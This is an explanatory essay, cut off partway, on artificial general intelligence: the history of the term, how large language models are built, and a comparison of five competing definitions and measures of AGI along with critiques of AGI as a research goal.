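# Artificial general intelligence and the comparison with alchemy

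## What is artificial general intelligence, and where did the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the idea of an AI system with abilities about as broad as a human's. Wang and Goertzel, two researchers who helped build a field under that name, describe its subject as intelligence that works as a general-purpose capability, is not confined to a narrow list of problems, and carries over to fundamentally new areas. People disagree about how broad the system's abilities must be and how good it must be at each task. They usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small family of tasks.

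A chess program is the standard example of AI that lacks general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It worked mainly by search. It generated sequences of legal moves and replies, scored the positions at the end of each, and picked the move with the best outcome its opponent could not prevent. This method works very well for chess, but Deep Blue could not fill in a tax return or even play draughts, which a decent chess player can learn in ten minutes. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a short survey of the field, Bennett (2025) notes that search gives answers one can verify but needs far more computation as the possibilities multiply, so it suits problems with a small number of well-defined parts. Most everyday problems are not like that. A system with general intelligence could handle the chess game, the tax return and a question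 about a sick dog, and it could learn the rules of draughts if it did not already know them.

### The original ambition

The broad goal is older than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

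Turing's test is relevant here because of the range of questions the interrogator may ask. Turing thought they could cover almost any field of human endeavour, except things like beauty contests and running races. In his sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (which the player declines to write), the sum of two five-digit numbers, and a move in a chess endgame. The player takes thirty seconds to answer the sum and is wrong by a hundred, as a person might be.

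Turing also had a reason to think that one machine might do all of it. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, so a new job requires only a new program, not new hardware. Although this didn't explain how to write the program, Turing guessed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes.

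The founding document of AI as a field is just as broad. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men. They conjectured that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They allowed that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but thought the main obstacle was their own inability to write good enough programs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into the field for its first sixty years. His blog post (Brooks, 2018) adds that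 the field is still far from that goal because it is hard, not because those researchers were lazy or dim.

### Why "AI" came to mean narrow tools

A second name was needed mostly because the general systems disappointed and the specialised ones worked. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Pennachin and Goertzel, describes two of the general systems. The General Problem Solver was an early program of symbolic AI, the approach that writes intelligence out as explicit rules operating on symbols. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and letter puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit. It did not learn anything, and its rigid procedure limited it to problems of roughly that kind. In the mid-1980s, the Cyc project set out to encode all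 of human common sense in formal logic by having trained staff type it in, which turned out to be an enormous job. Cyc produced a useful knowledge base and a specialised inference engine, but moved away from its original aim.

Meanwhile, programs for chess, medical diagnosis and algebra did what their builders wanted, and researchers could see these as steps toward general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel grant that this is partly true, but they argue that the best way to build one aspect of mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. They had a competing system to promote, so their diagnosis is not neutral, but their description of where most of the field had gone is more reliable.

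Talk of the larger goal also became embarrassing. Ben Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a slump in the field, people took anyone who spoke of building thinking machines for "a nutcase". TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster's news site, quotes Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, as saying that such people were considered eccentric at best and delusional at worst. Pennachin and Goertzel complain that colleagues treated the project like a perpetual motion machine. They answer that physics rules out perpetual motion, whereas no known science rules out AGI. This seems right, though a goal can be possible in principle even when no available method can achieve it.

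### How the new name arose

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud wrote it to warn that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. Versions of this test, whether a machine can replace a person, have been in use ever since.

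Almost nobody noticed Gubrud's paper when it appeared, and the phrase caught on only after it was coined again independently, as Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on approaches to powerful AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people by implying that their AI was not real. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it "lacked a certain pizazz", as he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, but he had nothing better. Gubrud's paper came to light a few years later. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese column, attributes to Legg an account in which a stranger joined an online discussion around 2005 and said he had invented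 the term, and the regulars asked who he was.

Accounts differ on when *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) was published. Goertzel gives 2005, while Springer, the publisher, lists the hardcover under 30 November 2006 with a copyright of 2007, so people usually cite 2007. TRT World dates the term itself to 2007, which is a decade too late. The book's epigraph is a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the four men behind the Dartmouth proposal, who by 2000 had concluded that his field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

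Goertzel needed more than a book title to establish a field, and he openly says he also wanted money and collaborators for his own project. In 2006 he and Bruce Klein, a futurist, ran a first workshop in Bethesda, largely with Klein's own money. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he realised there how many AI researchers had hidden their ambition to build general intelligence because they feared for their reputations. Annual conferences, deliberately open to every approach, began in 2008. Companies with far more money then took up the term. Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and others in 2010, with general intelligence as its aim. OpenAI, which started as a non-profit in 2015, put AGI at the centre of its stated mission and defined it in economic terms.

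### Consciousness, strong AI and superintelligence

Consciousness is one of three ideas that tend to get confused with AGI. Gubrud wrote explicitly that his systems would not have to be "conscious" or have any other trait their work did not require. Pennachin and Goertzel blurred the distinction a little by describing an AGI as having its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", but most later uses of the term are about what a system can do. In principle, one could determine what a system can do without knowing whether it has subjective experience, or the reverse.

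The phrase "strong AI" has two meanings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI, and contrasted it with "narrow AI", a term Goertzel (2007) believes he picked up from Kurzweil. Philosophers use it in John Searle's sense, for the thesis that a computer running the right program would really have a mind and not merely simulate one. Searle argued against this thesis by imagining a man in a room who answers Chinese messages perfectly by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese. Someone who finds this convincing can still expect AGI, because the room gives good answers even though the man doesn't understand them. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the phrase partly because of its double meaning and partly because the opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed an insulting description of a system like Deep Blue.

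Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. People often confuse it with AGI; *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a piece on future war from the US Marine Corps University, uses the terms superintelligence, AGI and strong AI interchangeably within two sentences. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were, in his view, general but barely able to form a sentence. The confusion does have a reasonable basis in Gubrud's argument that a machine reproducing human intelligence would probably surpass it, because the machine would not tire, would have direct access to calculators and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. If he is right, AGI could soon be followed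 by something well beyond it, though the two would still be different thresholds.

### How a current system is made

Most of the argument today concerns large language models (LLMs). The core of an LLM is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. The weights start out random, and a training procedure sets them, not a person.

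In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a passage as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then calculates which way to adjust each weight to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and adjusts them all. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

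Agüera y Arcas argues that continuing a text, though it looks as narrow a task as chess, is special because doing it well takes far more than grammar. The network needs a fact to continue "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and being able to do arithmetic helps it continue a worked sum. He calls language "AGI-complete" because once a system masters it, people can ask it for an open-ended range of things. Musser points out that human brains do not work like this, since people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. The argument therefore has to rest on how LLMs in particular turn out, not on an analogy with people.

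A network that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring process rewards some of them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like those more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model trained to predict their ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

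This last kind of reinforcement learning has produced models that reason step by step. Such a model writes out intermediate working before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. This takes more computing power per question. Bennett classes OpenAI's o3, an early example, as a hybrid that combines GPT-3's learned approximation with a more structured procedure.

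A model on its own only emits tokens. The software around it, called the harness, turns them into actions. When the output contains a request to search the web or run a program, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue, for minutes or for days. It can also keep notes for the model between sessions. One speaker at a World Science Festival event argued that the harness "is really symbolic AI", made up of loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and that most progress of the last couple of years came from such additions rather than from larger models. The description of the parts is fair, but their share of the progress is hard to establish because developers change the model and the harness at the same time.

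### Benchmarks and distribution shift

Researchers compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score depends on both the model and its harness. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, got scores up to 37 percentage points apart on the same problems depending on the interface. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told TRT World that a machine with a human's test result will not necessarily be able to do what that human can do. A person who passes the bar exam can normally also follow a conversation with a client, an ability that examiners assume but do not test. A machine may pass without that ability, and its training text may have included the exam questions.

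Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is later used on. An image classifier trained on daylight photographs may fail at night, even if it did well on a test made of other daylight photographs. Bennett expects this to remain a weakness of systems that rely on scale. He argues that they need very many examples, and novelty is by definition what we have few examples of, so models like GPT-4 struggle with it "and always will". I don't think "always" follows from the definition, since humans have few examples of novel things too. How well a system handles novelty depends on how much it can carry over from the cases it knows, which has to be measured.

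### The dispute

Whether any of this leads to AGI is contested, and critics have often called it alchemy since the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the word to AI in 1965. Some mean that these methods can no more produce AGI than heating and mixing base metals could produce gold. Others mean that researchers have recipes that work but no theory of why. Many researchers, however, expect AGI within years, and some say it is already here. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said so in 2023, and in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" at the launch of Astra. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

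## How can general intelligence be defined and measured?

Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" is hard to check because he did not say what would count as AGI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in the same month that AGI had arrived, also without defining it. There is no generally accepted test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, but many have been proposed. One is Turing's imitation game. Another, by Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, requires a system to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks. Such tests rest on definitions of AGI, and five prominent definitions measure quite different things.

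### Reward across all possible environments

The most mathematical definition comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, a theorist who had already worked out a model of a perfect agent. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) began by looking for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

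An environment, in their sense, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. They include every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. They write K for the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes an environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. The intelligence of an agent π is then

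$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

where μ runs over the environments and V is the total reward the agent can expect in each one.

The argument for these weights is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for choosing the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. Under these weights, Deep Blue rightly scores very low, because it earns reward only at chess and chess takes a fairly long program to describe.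 But running a hospital would take a much longer program, so, oddly, an agent's skill at running hospitals barely affects its score.

A simple example with three environments, A, B and C, shows how the sum works. The specialist earns full reward in A and none in B or C. The generalist earns moderate reward in A and full reward in B and C.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
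| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 0.004 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.25** | **0.19** |

The specialist wins, even though it fails completely in two environments out of three, because A has eight times the weight of B.

That result also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or technically on the "reference machine" that runs it. If a language has a built-in command for environment B, B has a short description and A may not. If another reference machine swaps the K values of A and B, the specialist's score falls to about 0.03, the generalist's rises to about 0.27, and the ranking reverses.

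Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change, but noted that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. However, a fixed number of bits in K becomes a multiplying factor in the weights. A three-bit translator would be enough to allow the swap in the toy case, and real translators are far longer.

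Eight years later, Hutter helped show how serious this problem can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) choose a reference machine that puts most of the weight on one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Weights chosen this way can bring any policy that a computer can carry out close to the maximum score, even a policy of doing nothing. The paper also considers AIXI, Hutter's perfect agent, which by construction has the highest possible score on its own machine. A version of AIXI built on a bad machine can score near the bottom on an ordinary one.

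They concede that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a good account of which machines are natural. One attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other failed because the stable ranking it sought does not exist. Another idea is to require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. A sensible choice need not rank a thermostat above a physicist, but a person has to judge what is sensible because the formula doesn't specify which machine to use.

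No program can compute K in general, so the score can only be approximated. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting the results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) warn that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. The scale also doesn't specify a score at which AGI begins. Legg and Hutter weren't even sure that a human would score well, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

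### Skill gained for a given amount of experience

A lookup table can do well on the Legg–Hutter measure because, as Leike and Hutter observe, an agent need only memorise what AIXI would do for a large enough number of opening steps. This is a problem for people who think intelligence is the ability to solve problems without having memorised the answers.

The AI researcher François Chollet built his definition around this complaint. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill is only the output of intelligence. With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. *On the link between conscious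 function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) expresses this as the speed at which a system acquires skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs.

Two programs could both reach the standard of a decent club player at a newly invented board game, one after fifty games, starting with little more than the ability to see the board, and the other after five million. Someone who tests only their play will rate them equal, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

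Legg and Hutter considered including efficiency in their definition but decided against it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This is a good argument against counting computing resources, but Chollet's ratio counts experience and prior knowledge instead. Legg and Hutter's measure also penalizes slow learning, since an agent misses out on reward while it learns. The two measures differ mainly on built-in knowledge, which Legg and Hutter's does not penalize. Pei Wang, one of the founders of the AGI field, goes further than Chollet. Bennett cites Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, which include the computing power that Legg and Hutter left out.

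The main weakness of Chollet's definition is that the ratio's denominator is very hard to measure. An LLM has trained on trillions of tokens, and it is unclear how many of them count as experience of a given puzzle. A human child has had little practice but starts with whatever evolution put into the brain. Chollet's formal version measures these quantities with the same mathematics of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter use, so it is subjective in the same way, as Bennett points out.

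Chollet proposes comparing machines with people on tasks for which both start with similar basic knowledge. His ARC-AGI benchmarks do this with puzzles meant to be unfamiliar to whoever takes them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks, cautions that even a near-perfect score on the latest version would not prove that a system is AGI. A score on new puzzles still measures skill, and we can use it to judge efficiency only if we also know what the system practised on.

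The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. For example, an elderly judge may now pick up new skills slowly but reason superbly about difficult cases. Her reasoning counts for little under Chollet's definition, though most people would give her a lot of credit for it.

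### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. One axis, breadth, separates narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis is performance compared with people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Deep Blue ranks very high on performance but is narrow. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, "Competent AGI" is the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

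This is probably the easiest of the five definitions to use in conversation. It lets people discuss how general a system is separately from how well it performs, and it distinguishes AGI from superintelligence without mathematics. Its main weakness is that someone still has to decide which tasks belong to the "wide range" and how many of them a system must pass.

Later authors disagree about where the framework put the language models of its day. Aguilera Briones reports that it rated them "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that it rated them "competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level. Both descriptions might be partly right, since a model can beat half of skilled adults at some tasks, such as writing a short essay, but at too few to count as competent overall. The disagreement suggests that much depends on how results are combined across tasks. Percentiles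 on each task don't settle this, for example when a system is in the 99th percentile on sixty tasks and the 10th on the other forty.

### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

Psychologists have studied the combination of abilities for over a century. They found early on that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls it surprising that the AI debate about general intelligence has gone on largely without reference to this work.

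*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as good as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. To make the definition measurable, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern IQ tests follow. Psychologists built this theory by analysing many test results to see which scores rise and fall together. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. The paper selects ten broad abilities, gives each 10 points and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. A system that scores 100 points counts as an AGI.

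| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

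Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, which is the most striking result in the table. The tests are easy for people. The examiner might ask about a person the model "met" yesterday, the ending of a draft novel it read the day before, or a grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this gap by giving the model enormous amounts of text at once, using working memory in place of long-term memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

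Their definition is much more concrete than the others, and anyone who disagrees with a score can repeat the test. But tests designed for people can mislead about machines, as Mitchell warned. Legg and Hutter made the same objection to an earlier proposal of this kind in 2007, arguing that a computer might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for answering IQ questions and useless at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by describing tasks in general terms rather than listing fixed questions, and by advising testers to rephrase questions that a model may have seen in training. This helps against memorised answers, but it does not restore the link between abilities that makes a test score so informative in people. A person who got full marks in mathematics would probably have at least a passable memory, whereas GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero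 for storing memories.

The weights are debatable too, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Full marks require mastery of everything on the list, so many people with university degrees would score below 100.

### What an average hides

Adding up the ten scores amounts to averaging them, so a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would get a total of 90, the same as a system that scored 9 out of 10 on everything. Hendrycks and colleagues use the first case to show how their total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside it.

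Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of adding up. He uses the family of generalised means,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the s's are the scores on each ability, now out of 100, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down harder. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, for which one multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, so a single zero brings everything to zero. For the system with nine perfect scores and no memory, the result is 90 at p = 1, 81 at p = ½ and 0 at p = 0. The system that scores 90 on everything gets 90 every time.

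Fourati averages the results over the whole range of p from −1 to 1 instead of picking one value. GPT-4 then scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24. (He gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58, but the ten published scores add up to 57.) He is encouraged that GPT-5 Pro's score on a hard reasoning benchmark, about 18 per cent, is nearer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages are on unrelated scales and could easily be close by coincidence.

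The zeros would also make the calculation break down, so Fourati replaces each one with a tiny positive number, and some of his results depend on the number he chose. He reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. The true value is zero, and a replacement ten thousand times smaller would have given about 6.

Fourati's measure is designed to be very sensitive to the weakest ability. He considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 out of 100 on memory storage. On the published scores, that change raises the ordinary average from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from zero to about 54. Whether so large a jump is reasonable depends on whether general intelligence requires memory. Some patients with brain damage can no longer form new memories but can still hold a conversation and solve a problem put in front of them. They are badly impaired, but it would be strange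 to say that they have no general intelligence. The ordinary average penalizes a zero too little, the geometric mean seems to penalize it too much, and Fourati's compromise is hard to justify except as a middle ground between them.

The same problem occurs within each ability. GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech, two out of three for voice quality, and zero for distinguishing the sounds within words, for rhythm and for musical judgement. Fourati calculates that the geometric mean for this ability would be close to zero.

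### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This measures something governments and workers care about directly. The definition also descends from Gubrud's test of whether a machine can replace a person in an industrial or military operation.

The charter gives no procedure for measuring whether machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work. One could compare machines with people in every occupation, but "most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and the answers might differ. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so a system without a body might score very well on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which deliberately leaves out physical skills, and still fall short of the charter's definition. Raising one's own children may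 not count at all, because nobody pays for it. Changing prices can also affect the result. If machines become so good at translation that it is almost free, translation becomes a smaller part of the economy, and the machines' share of valuable work can shrink.

The charter also refers to "systems" in the plural. A thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, could together outperform humans at most valuable work without any of them being general. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a related objection to counting an AI as AGI once it can generate $100 billion in profit, a test that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. This objection seems decisive against the profit test, but it is less damaging to the charter because an iPhone does not outperform humans at most work.

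An economic definition of general intelligence takes years to apply, because the best evidence is machines replacing people, and firms are slow to reorganise. Aguilera Briones cites an expert survey in which the median date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which concerns what the economy does with machines rather than what they can do, the even-odds date was 2116, nearly seventy years later.

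### Where the definitions agree and where they part

All five definitions require breadth, so Deep Blue meets none of them. They also judge a system by what it achieves and leave out consciousness. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Chollet's definition is a partial exception because it considers how a system acquired its skill as well as how skilled it is. Each definition also depends on people deciding which tasks matter and how much. Hendrycks and colleagues do this openly by assigning ten equal weights, Legg and Hutter do it by choosing a reference machine, and OpenAI's charter relies on what customers pay for.

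These choices matter partly because the definitions can rank the same systems in quite different orders. Suppose one system drafts contracts, writes software and analyses accounts better than nearly all professionals, after training on most of the text ever written, but retains nothing from one day to the next. It might meet OpenAI's definition if employers can work around the missing memory. It cannot score more than 90 on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, and it scores much lower on Fourati's. Its rating under Chollet's definition would depend on how much of its skill came from sheer volume of practice. Now suppose a second system has the knowledge of a bright ten-year-old and can learn almost any new skill in an afternoon. Chollet's definition would favour it strongly. It would fail OpenAI's definition on the day of its release, because the work of a ten-year-old has little economic value,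 but it might meet that definition a few months later.

Aguilera Briones tried something similar with real definitions and a real claim, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The levels framework, the psychological tests and Chollet's approach did not, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, so another assessor might get different results. The wording of the claim also leaves a lot open. "Outperforms a well-educated adult" sounds like the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, but "on many cognitive tasks" drops their requirement that the system match the adult on all ten abilities, including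 the one on which GPT-5 scored zero.

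## Is AGI a well-formed scientific goal?

Some researchers think AGI is hard to define because the idea itself is flawed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence. Other critics accept that the idea makes sense but think it leads to bad research, or that it stays vague because people benefit from the vagueness.

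### Is any intelligence general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make his case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution made humans specialists in surviving in the physical world, so walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, while the reverse is true for computers. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, only seems good at chess because we compare him with other humans. He is not good compared with a computer, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult.

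This example concerns how well humans play chess, not how many things they can do. Humans did not evolve to play chess, but they invented it, and most people can learn to play both chess and the violin passably and can learn some tax law.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose a searcher may open two of four closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1, to look for a 1. There are 16 ways to fill the boxes. Whichever two the searcher opens, even if the first result guides the second choice, both will contain 0 in exactly 4 of the 16 cases, so every strategy succeeds in 12. The theorem extends this to search problems of any size. Averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally, all methods that never look in the same place twice do equally well.

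Now suppose the first and last boxes always contain different numbers, which leaves eight arrangements. Opening the first and last boxes succeeds in all eight, while opening the first two succeeds in only six. The strategies tied before only because every arrangement counted equally. Almost all possible problems have no pattern, but the problems people want to solve are full of regularities. A method that exploits common regularities can therefore beat its rivals on nearly all the problems people want to solve, with the offsetting losses falling on patternless ones. So the theorem does not rule out a learner that is good at a very wide range of real tasks. It also applies to brains, so it cannot show that a machine must be narrower than a person.

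Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, and it assumes that effort spent on one task does little for the others. That is sometimes true, and they cite "negative transfer", in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another. But they accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, as learning to read helps with both law and cookery.

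Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already disputed LeCun's view in December 2025. He posted on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which in Legg and Hutter's sense covers every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis claimed only that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. In their view, humans feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

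Hassabis is right to separate the two ideas, but his argument about the brain doesn't establish much. With unlimited memory and time and the right program, a home computer from 1982 could also compute anything computable, and nobody thinks it was intelligent. The problem with the reply to him is that it counts all possible functions equally, as the theorem does, so nearly all the functions humans can't learn are noise that nobody wants to learn. Both sides accept that humans can learn many useful things but not everything, which is all that a goal of machines "about as broad as a human being" requires.

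Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the name of a field's goal matters because it affects what people try to build. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They expect specialized systems to reach it first, and cite AlphaFold, which DeepMind built only to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that one AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialized system at either. They may be right, but a general system could run AlphaFold when it needed a protein's shape, as a biochemist does.

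Their proposal also does not fully meet their own standards. They want a goal to be feasible, consistent and measurable, but they leave "useful" undefined, so nobody can draw up the list of tasks on which to time the learner. A system that could learn to beat humans at everything humans do would also be at least as broad as a human, so the proposal keeps most of the ambition even though it drops the word "general". It mainly brings the goal close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge.

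### Does the goal harm research?

A coherent goal can still be bad for the people who pursue it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

They call one the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. OpenAI's executives provide an example. Huxiu points out that within ten days around the launch of Astra, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was not quite at AGI, its chief research officer said it was 80 per cent of the way there, and Brockman made his "AGI era" remark.

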